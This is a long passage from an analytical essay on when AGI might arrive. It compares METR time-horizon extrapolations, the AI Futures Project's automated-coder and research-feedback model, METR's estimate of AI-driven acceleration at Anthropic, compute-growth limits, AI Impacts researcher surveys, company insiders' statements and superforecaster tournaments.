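An extrapolation shows how much the doubling time matters. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since surpassed, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, as 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency, so a working year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

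log₂(2,004 / 4.82) ≈ 8.7

| Success rate | Horizon in November 2025 | Doublings to a work-year | Date if doubling every 7 months | Date at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 8.7 | December 2030 | July 2028 |
| 80% | 27 min | 12.1 | December 2032 | July 2029 |

The choice of trend moves the date by two and a half to three and a half years, and requiring a higher success rate moves it by one or two years. All four dates are 2032 or earlier, so the doubling time has little bearing on whether this method predicts AGI by 2050. Disagreement is mainly about whether the trend will last and whether an AI that can complete tasks that take a person a work-year counts as AGI.

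Second Thoughts denies that success on METR's long tasks would show that AI can replace workers. The tasks come mostly from software and have clear right answers, while most jobs include work that is hard to specify or score. Completing a year-long task half the time also falls far short of replacing the person who does it. METR's Megan Kinniment, whom 張 quotes, accepts that at 50% reliability the economic effects might be milder than one would expect from the task length, but she thinks it would be enough to speed up AI research a great deal.

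The measurements also become less certain as tasks get longer. METR's upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, so its 50% horizon had grown without any gain in reliability on shorter tasks.

### The shape of the curve

A constant doubling time is itself an assumption. Some forecasters expect doublings to get quicker, because an AI that can carry out a month's work may need few new skills to carry out a year's. In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal attacked the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo and others, largely because of how it handled this idea. In one version of that model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

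D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes seven months, a system with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes reaches a work-year in 42 months. A system with a horizon of one minute takes 58 months, only 16 months longer. At a constant doubling time, the difference would be nearly five years. Assuming this curve therefore largely determines the forecast before any data on current systems are considered.

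The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, conceded much of this in August 2026. It described two huge weaknesses in forecasting from horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, had distrusted the earlier model's forecast of a superhuman coder in December 2028 and set his own median at 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

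### How the AI Futures model works

The project's current model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. A company has an automated coder if, as the leading company, it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August version estimates when this will happen by combining three weighted methods. The older method extrapolates METR's time horizons. Another extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many benchmarks into one score.

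The modellers give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes no difference, uplift is 1, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. With a present uplift u, a target uplift U and a doubling time d for the excess, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 4.2 doublings over about 21 months and put the automated coder in spring 2028. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, because METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and thought the result was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, would move it to autumn 2027. These widely different estimates of present uplift therefore change the date by less than three years, provided the excess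 over 1 keeps doubling every five months.

In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Fast coding lets a laboratory run experiments sooner, but somebody still has to pick good ones, and its computers can run only so many at a time. When AI also matches the best people at research taste, it reaches the model's "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, where a company would prefer AI with no human researchers to the world's best human team without AI.

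In the third stage, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The model tracks this through effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In the model, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. In the August version, a company also has to train a new AI before it benefits from a new algorithm, which makes the fastest accelerations less likely.

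Davidson's research equation, dA/dt = δLA^φ, shows when such a loop speeds up. If AI does the research, and research labour L is proportional to A^λ, where A is the level of technology, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). When λ + φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as A improves. When it is below 1, growth slows even with no human involved, because ideas get harder to find more quickly than AI adds researchers. The debate about an intelligence explosion is largely over whether λ + φ exceeds 1 when the supply of chips is fixed.

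A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research, so it isn't AGI. The project's nearest equivalent to AGI, which comes later still in the model, is a "top-expert-dominating AI" that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher standard of performance than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional.

### The forecasts of 2026

The project updated its forecasts in April, in August and on 10 November. All the recent forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The August dates were only slightly earlier than the April ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His colleague Brendan Halstead's version of the model put the chance of the automated coder at about 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures overconfident and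 cut them to 60% and 80% to allow for whatever the model had missed.

Less than three months later, the forecasts moved sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their probabilities for the top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The biggest reason was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The forecasters calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the model's distributions, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. In August the forecasters had judged that real progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, but METR's figures imply that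 this speed-up came five months earlier than in that scenario.

They reached the new dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
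| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data. Most of them depend on data from one company over about a year, and the data on automation levels and staff uplift are Anthropic's own. The earliest date is also the most fragile. Lifland and colleagues got it by running the old model many times with different settings and discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate. Few runs matched, and those that did had unusual settings, so the result is good only if the model is right and the world is unusual. A fault in the model could also explain why so few runs matched. The team looked for such faults and came to no strong conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. They say that they published in a hurry and that the work may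 contain errors, but they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main result.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw internal benchmark results, figures on training computation and data on unreleased models, and they conducted about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents their findings, which Anthropic had the right to redact.

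METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR "would not be surprised" if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the AI-driven speed-up is between 1.2 and 2.6 times. At the low end, there would have been little AI-driven speed-up for the AI Futures model to explain.

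The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included every developer's models. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A forecast of the first superhuman researcher depends mainly on the fastest company, so 1.4 for the whole field doesn't refute a 2027 date. But that result makes it more likely that part of the 1.9 reflects a quirk in how Anthropic's models score.

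After Anthropic released its Mythos model, Todd questioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether progress had sped up, since Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training computation might explain it. METR could examine more data points, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, which answers much of Todd's second doubt.

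The 80% share is less well supported than the speed-up itself. METR calls the share very uncertain and thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought.

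Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, progress wouldn't be 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time and computers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. If the same relation holds at other speeds, progress rises with roughly the 0.4 power of staff speed. Staff working 12 times as fast would then make progress 2.7 times as fast, and the 1.7-fold progress that Lifland and colleagues infer would need staff to work 3.7 times as fast. At publication, Redwood Research estimated that staff were actually working about 1.55 times as fast. Its author wrote that a true fourfold gain would cut his median wait for an automated coder from four years to 1.3. METR's numbers, taken at face value, are close to that case.

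METR points out possible errors in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier years used as the baseline. On the other hand, the speed-up may grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the work and isn't confident in this judgment.

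Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had unusual access and reports that it took no payment, so its judgement deserves more weight than a company's own claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed openly with the company, finding it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Still, a shift of more than a year in a published forecast now depends largely on a number whose plausible range includes a modest speed-up and whose best evidence is mostly secret.

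### Why computing growth may slow

The growth in computation that drives all these forecasting models can't last. Companies have trained larger AI models partly by spending a larger share of their money on them, and that share can't rise forever. Epoch AI's default inputs start from a training run that cost $60 million in 2023 and have spending grow by 34% to 91% a year. At the lower rate, the largest run would cost about $9 billion in 2040. At the higher rate, it would cost $3.7 trillion, roughly an eighth of current annual US output. Growth at the higher rate would have to slow well before 2040, and limits on electricity and chip factories could slow it sooner.

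Some of the XPT forecasters expected the limits to appear much earlier. According to Hadshar's post, they thought that the supply of text was running short, that no company could afford the extrapolated budgets, and that nobody wants to run one experiment for more than a few months. They underestimated how much companies were willing to spend, but each of those limits still applies at some level of spending.

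In the earlier illustration, where algorithms improve by 30% a year, E grew 2.4-fold a year. If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, E grows 1.7-fold a year, and each tenfold gain takes a little over four years instead of less than three. If algorithms triple each year, the slowdown is milder, with each tenfold gain taking about 20 months instead of 16. Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, because researchers need computers to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

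The modellers reply that AI may get good enough at research before the limits take effect. Software could then improve quickly on existing chips, if λ + φ is above 1. AI might also design better chips or help to build factories. Halstead thinks that if such hardware research were counted, the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. The disagreement is then about whether AI gets good enough at research before the limits take effect, and METR's finding of no bottleneck within 12 months doesn't settle what happens in 2032.

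### Why most of the probability falls before 2040

The race explains the shape of these forecasts. In a model like Cotra's, let x(t) be the logarithm of the computation available in year t, and let p(x) be the probability density of the requirement at that level. The chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is approximately

p(x(t)) × dx/dt

so it is high when computation is growing fast. If growth is fastest in the 2020s and early 2030s, those years cover the most ground and collect the most probability. Once growth slows, each year covers less, and the curve flattens. The Direct Approach reaches 50% in 2036, gains another 20 points by 2050 and only 10 more in the following half-century. Cotra's original curve was flatter, with less than half of its probability before 2050, because she assumed slow algorithmic progress and allowed for enormous requirements. The AI Futures model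 adds the research feedback loop, which pulls the probability further forward.

Epoch AI's review includes a model with no such sprint, and it gives later dates. It forecasts whole brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a scanned human brain. In this model, emulation arrives only once there is enough computing power, a funded project, a good enough scanner and enough neuroscience. The median date is 2064, and the probability by 2050 is 25%. A missing scientific discovery would delay AGI in the same way, but the models that forecast from computing power and uplift have no separate term for one.

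If 2050 arrived without AGI, and no ban or catastrophe explained its absence, these models would have to be wrong in one of a few ways. AGI could require an amount of computation high in Cotra's range, more than anyone could afford after the slowdown of the 2030s. Coding uplift could stop growing at fivefold or tenfold because some part of engineering stayed hard for AI, so the automated coder would never arrive. AI could take over coding but remain mediocre at choosing which experiments to run. Or it could do research very well but find that each improvement took more effort than the last, so that the burst of progress faded within a few years. AI could also become excellent at research whose results a computer can check, while people were still needed in law, management and teaching.

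Some of these failures would be visible long before 2050. If the November forecasts are right, Anthropic's speed-up should keep rising through 2027. If it is still near 2 at the end of that year without a deliberate slowdown, both the version of the model that predicts February 2027 and Lifland and colleagues' forecasts will have failed. A forecast of AGI by 2050 would be weakened much less, because it leaves another 23 years for computing power, better algorithms or some new method to make up the shortfall.

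## What AI researchers and company insiders expect

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a handful of forecasters, whereas AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. It has run four surveys, and the researchers' dates have moved earlier with each new one. Portfolio reports the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

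| Survey | Respondents | HLMI reaches 50% | Wait from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The biggest shift came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024, so the respondents had not seen the models of the past two years.

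The latest forecast has a median of 2042, so its probability of HLMI by 2050 is above 50%. In the 2023 forecast, the probability rises by 30 percentage points in the 16 years before the median, then takes 63 years to rise by another 30. If the probability in the latest forecast slows in the same way after its median, it will be between about 54% and 65% in 2050.

### From answers to a curve

AI Impacts surveys everyone it can reach who published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. For the 2023 round, it found addresses for 20,066 authors, offered them $50 each and got answers from 15% of the working addresses (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). For the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After it removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

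A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this bias is probably small, partly because the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Invitees who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Those who did take part expected HLMI earlier, so the group's underrepresentation makes the combined date slightly too late. Grace still calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

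The sample also has too few people from the companies that build the most capable models. Portfolio reports that the survey team expects this because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Respondents' dates depend heavily on whether AI Impacts asks them with fixed probabilities or with fixed years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023:

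| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents put even odds of HLMI at 2043 when given fixed probabilities and asked for years, but at 2063 when given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Linear interpolation puts the chance of HLMI by 2050 at about 59% with the first wording and 37% with the second. The published forecast combines the two.

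The gamma curves that AI Impacts averages each have only two adjustable parameters, so a curve usually can't match all three of a person's answers exactly. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which is 777 times the odds. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

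How the answers are averaged matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by some year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32%, but the median is 5%. A few confident optimists pull the mean up in the early years, and a few confident pessimists hold it down centuries later, so the averaged curve is very spread out. Adamczewski took the median instead and pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, giving each question equal weight.

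| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for full automation is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The same survey therefore gives a chance by 2050 of just over 50% for HLMI, but about 20% for either full automation or his pooled milestone. He has very low confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean, so his dates aren't simply corrections to the published ones. Another standard method, the geometric mean of odds, can't be used without altering the data, because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%.

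Respondents disagree widely, however their answers are combined. On Adamczewski's pooled measure, a quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

In the December 2024 survey, the forecast probability of full automation of labour reaches 50% in 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey and 105 in the 2022 survey, when the 50% date for full automation was 2164.

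Researchers expect HLMI much sooner than full automation, which is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* calls "every task" a very high bar, which makes the earlier date for HLMI even stranger.

The gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts doesn't require any individual to be inconsistent, because AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about full automation. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this could explain a gap of half a century only if respondents expected a great deal of disruption. Respondents asked about full automation first estimate when particular occupations will be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's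 work in detail may remind them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

Researchers are also more divided about full automation. Adamczewski plotted the chances they gave full automation by 2080 and 2100, and found one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. He found no such split for HLMI. The median date for full automation falls between these two groups, so it describes few researchers' views.

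Between 2016 and 2023, researchers became much less inclined to think full automation would take centuries, but early full automation did not become much more plausible to them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 2023 answers under the same wording were 40, 70 and 100 years. The date for a 90% chance moved from 2216 to 2123, while the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2066 to 2063.

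People who cite a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either milestone, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. An economist who uses the HLMI median as the date when machines can do all jobs ignores the much later answer to a nearly identical question.

Researchers' views of what follows HLMI have barely changed. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% thought it likely or quite likely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within two years of HLMI was 20% in both surveys, and within thirty years it was 80%. Researchers expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2016, but they were no more confident in the rapid feedback that drives the AI Futures forecasts.

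### What company insiders say

Leaders of AI companies talk about much earlier dates, usually for less demanding milestones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a computer for days or weeks. It doesn't have to do physical work, so his milestone is closer to LEAP's AGI than to HLMI. Because 2026 is the early end of his range, it can't be compared directly with the survey's median of 2042.

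Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which makes 2030 roughly his median date. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, whether or not it would be cheaper than a worker.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that its new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. That hint is much weaker than a claim that Astra already meets the charter's definition.

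Others at the companies indirectly reveal their expectations when they discuss AI's dangers. Insider.gr also reports that the head of a safety team at Anthropic sees a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. This implies a more than 10% chance that AI powerful enough to do so exists by 2036. The chance of such an AI could be higher, because it might also arrive without killing everyone.

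The most concrete near-term date is mid-2028, when some tentative extrapolations reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) have AI completing months-long AI research projects. The paper says people should take full automation of AI research over the next few years seriously. AI research might be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows well and would gain a large advantage over competitors by automating them. Most of these reasons don't apply to nursing or plumbing, so the date could be right for AI research but decades too early for full automation of labour.

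### Researchers who expect a longer route

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He thinks AI needs to learn models of the world that let it predict the effects of its actions. One objection is that blind children become intelligent without the visual data. His argument also applies more strongly to HLMI, which includes physical work, than to a definition like LEAP's that excludes it.

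Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. More training data covers more cases, but new ones keep arising, and a system that handles only familiar cases can't replace someone whose job includes unfamiliar ones. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driver-assistance software, emphasises reliability. In his experience, raising it from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, which is why convincing demonstrations of self-driving cars appeared so long before usable products. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of the jobs. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. AI agents can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, but many jobs give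 no sign that a mistake has happened.

Tests on actual work give some support to this view. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a benchmark Berkeley researchers built to check claims that agents would replace most knowledge workers within a year or two. Leading systems completed only about one in four of its tasks, which came from working professionals. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the result is better evidence of how far those predictions exceeded the abilities of systems at the time than of what AI can do now.

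Many researchers think current methods are not enough to reach AGI. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, 52.4% of the 103 researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that existing methods suffice. Yet 66% said AGI already exists or will within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it will exist within five years or already does. They may think the breakthrough is coming soon or has already happened.

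It is hard to predict when breakthroughs will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of language models, which improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, an international panel that reviews AI every five years concluded that adding more data and computing power is running into limits, but also that few people had predicted five years ago where AI would be today.

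A forecaster could agree with LeCun that AI needs a new approach and still expect AGI by 2050. Deep learning went from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to today's systems in 14 years, and 24 years remain until 2050. To show that AGI by 2050 is unlikely, sceptics also need to argue that many ideas are missing, or that researchers will find them much more slowly than they have in recent years.

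The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a different argument in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. He takes self-improving AI seriously but thinks nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His research examines the factors besides capability that determine whether AI is useful in practice. These factors could delay the economic effects of AGI for years without making AGI less likely.

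### How far to trust insiders

The best reason to listen to company insiders is that they see the evidence first. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, staff at leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. METR found unreleased models at Anthropic that outsiders didn't know about. If those models show that progress has sped up, surveys of academics will reflect the change months or years late.

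Insiders' access to AI systems doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, however. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 12 times, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Similarly, the students in Buehler's planning research knew their own theses better than anyone else did, yet expected to finish them much earlier than they did.

Selection bias is harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. The problem is probably worse inside AI companies, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to join a firm that is trying to build it. Field and colleagues found company researchers less sceptical of explosive growth than academics. But better information could also explain this difference, and we can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right.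 Tracking people's forecasts as they join and leave AI companies would help to separate the two.

Some evidence suggests that insiders don't talk about imminent AGI only to raise money. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says that executives moderate their language in public and express more fear in private. The article also quotes Yoshua Bengio, an academic with no model to sell, who said that AI once expected in decades or centuries "might be just in a few years". Coxon's account makes deliberate hype less likely, but he is only one witness, sincere people can be wrong, and his account does not rule out selection effects.

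The weight an executive's statement deserves depends on how much more likely the executive would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of saying that AGI is close if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Hearing the statement multiplies the odds that AGI is close by only 1.5, which moves a forecaster from 50% to 60%. Statements that go against the company's interests deserve more weight. Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower AI development is a better sign of what he expects than a prediction in a sales pitch, although a leading company could also benefit if everyone slowed down.

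Adding the missing insiders to the AI Impacts survey would not change its result much by itself. If the existing respondents gave HLMI an average 60% chance by 2050, and staff at the leading companies gave it 90%, making those staff a tenth of the sample would raise the average to 63%. Their answers would need half the total weight to raise it to 75%.

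## What superforecasters and forecasting platforms expect

Superforecasters earned the name by forecasting political and economic events more accurately than other people in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Those forecasts usually covered months rather than decades, and most superforecasters lack expertise in AI. In 2022 they thought AGI was much further away than experts did. By the spring of 2026 the two groups nearly agreed, with the superforecasters' median date slightly earlier than the experts'.

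### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They worked in teams, revised their forecasts as they read one another's arguments, and could win prizes for good written explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 for decades, so on long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages participants to think hard, but also to stay close to the consensus they expect.

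One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. It uses one person's judgement instead of a test for AGI.

| Median answer | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

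The larger expert group includes specialists in nuclear and biological risk. There are only five AI experts, so one person's change of mind can move their median a long way. The standard deviation of their estimates tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%.

Tournament participants also forecast when a single "advanced AI" system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

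### Different wordings, different answers

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey that defined AGI differently, as any scenario in which cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI transformed the world as profoundly as such systems would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. The experts gave it 25%, and the AI experts among them 20%.

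The superforecasters who answered both the follow-up and the Bostrom question had put the chance of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists at 21% by 2050 and 74.9% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 43% by 2070, more than three times the follow-up figure.

Some of the difference is reasonable. Bostrom might declare that AGI exists based on what a system can do in a laboratory, long before it is cheap enough to replace workers. The groups also differ, since 78 superforecasters answered the follow-up and only about 30 of them had forecast the Bostrom question. The follow-up also had no scoring or teamwork. ChatGPT came out during the follow-up, but that was more likely to raise the answers than lower them.

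However, superforecasters also contradicted themselves within the follow-up. About 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Their median chance that world output would jump more than 15% above its previous peak in some year was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so some respondents must have given inconsistent answers. Experts were no more consistent about when AGI would arrive, as 36% gave it at least even odds by 2070 while 61% agreed with the 50-year statement.

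These answers suggest that many participants had no settled probability of AGI and worked one out from each question's wording. "Superforecasters give AGI 20% by 2050" and "superforecasters give AGI 13% by 2070" are both accurate reports of the same project, so quoting only one can make superforecasters look either moderately open to AGI or strongly sceptical of it. The difference between the groups was more consistent than either number, with the experts' median about twice the superforecasters' under both wordings.

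### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, so researchers can compare the groups.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured where the spread in the experts' early forecasts came from. Total variance is the sum of two parts:

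total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Disagreement between the experts' central forecasts made up about half the variance, and uncertainty within each expert's forecast made up the other half. If the experts all adopted the same central forecast, the variance would therefore halve, but the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%. These shares are averages over all the questions, so the split for AGI alone may differ.

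In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if they do. This implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so their chance by 2050 must be slightly higher. Suppose their distribution of years has the same shape as the experts' but lies three years earlier. Then about 55% of it falls by 2050, which implies an overall chance of about 44% (0.8 × 0.55).

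How far such a product lies from the panel's real median depends on which panellists hold which views. Suppose three panellists give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that agreement comes before 2100, and the same three give chances of 20%, 50% and 70% that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, so their product is 40%. But these six answers can belong to people in different combinations:

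| | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C | Median of the three products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pairing | 60% × 50% = 30% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 95% × 70% = 67% | 30% |
| Another pairing | 60% × 20% = 12% | 80% × 70% = 56% | 95% × 50% = 48% | 48% |

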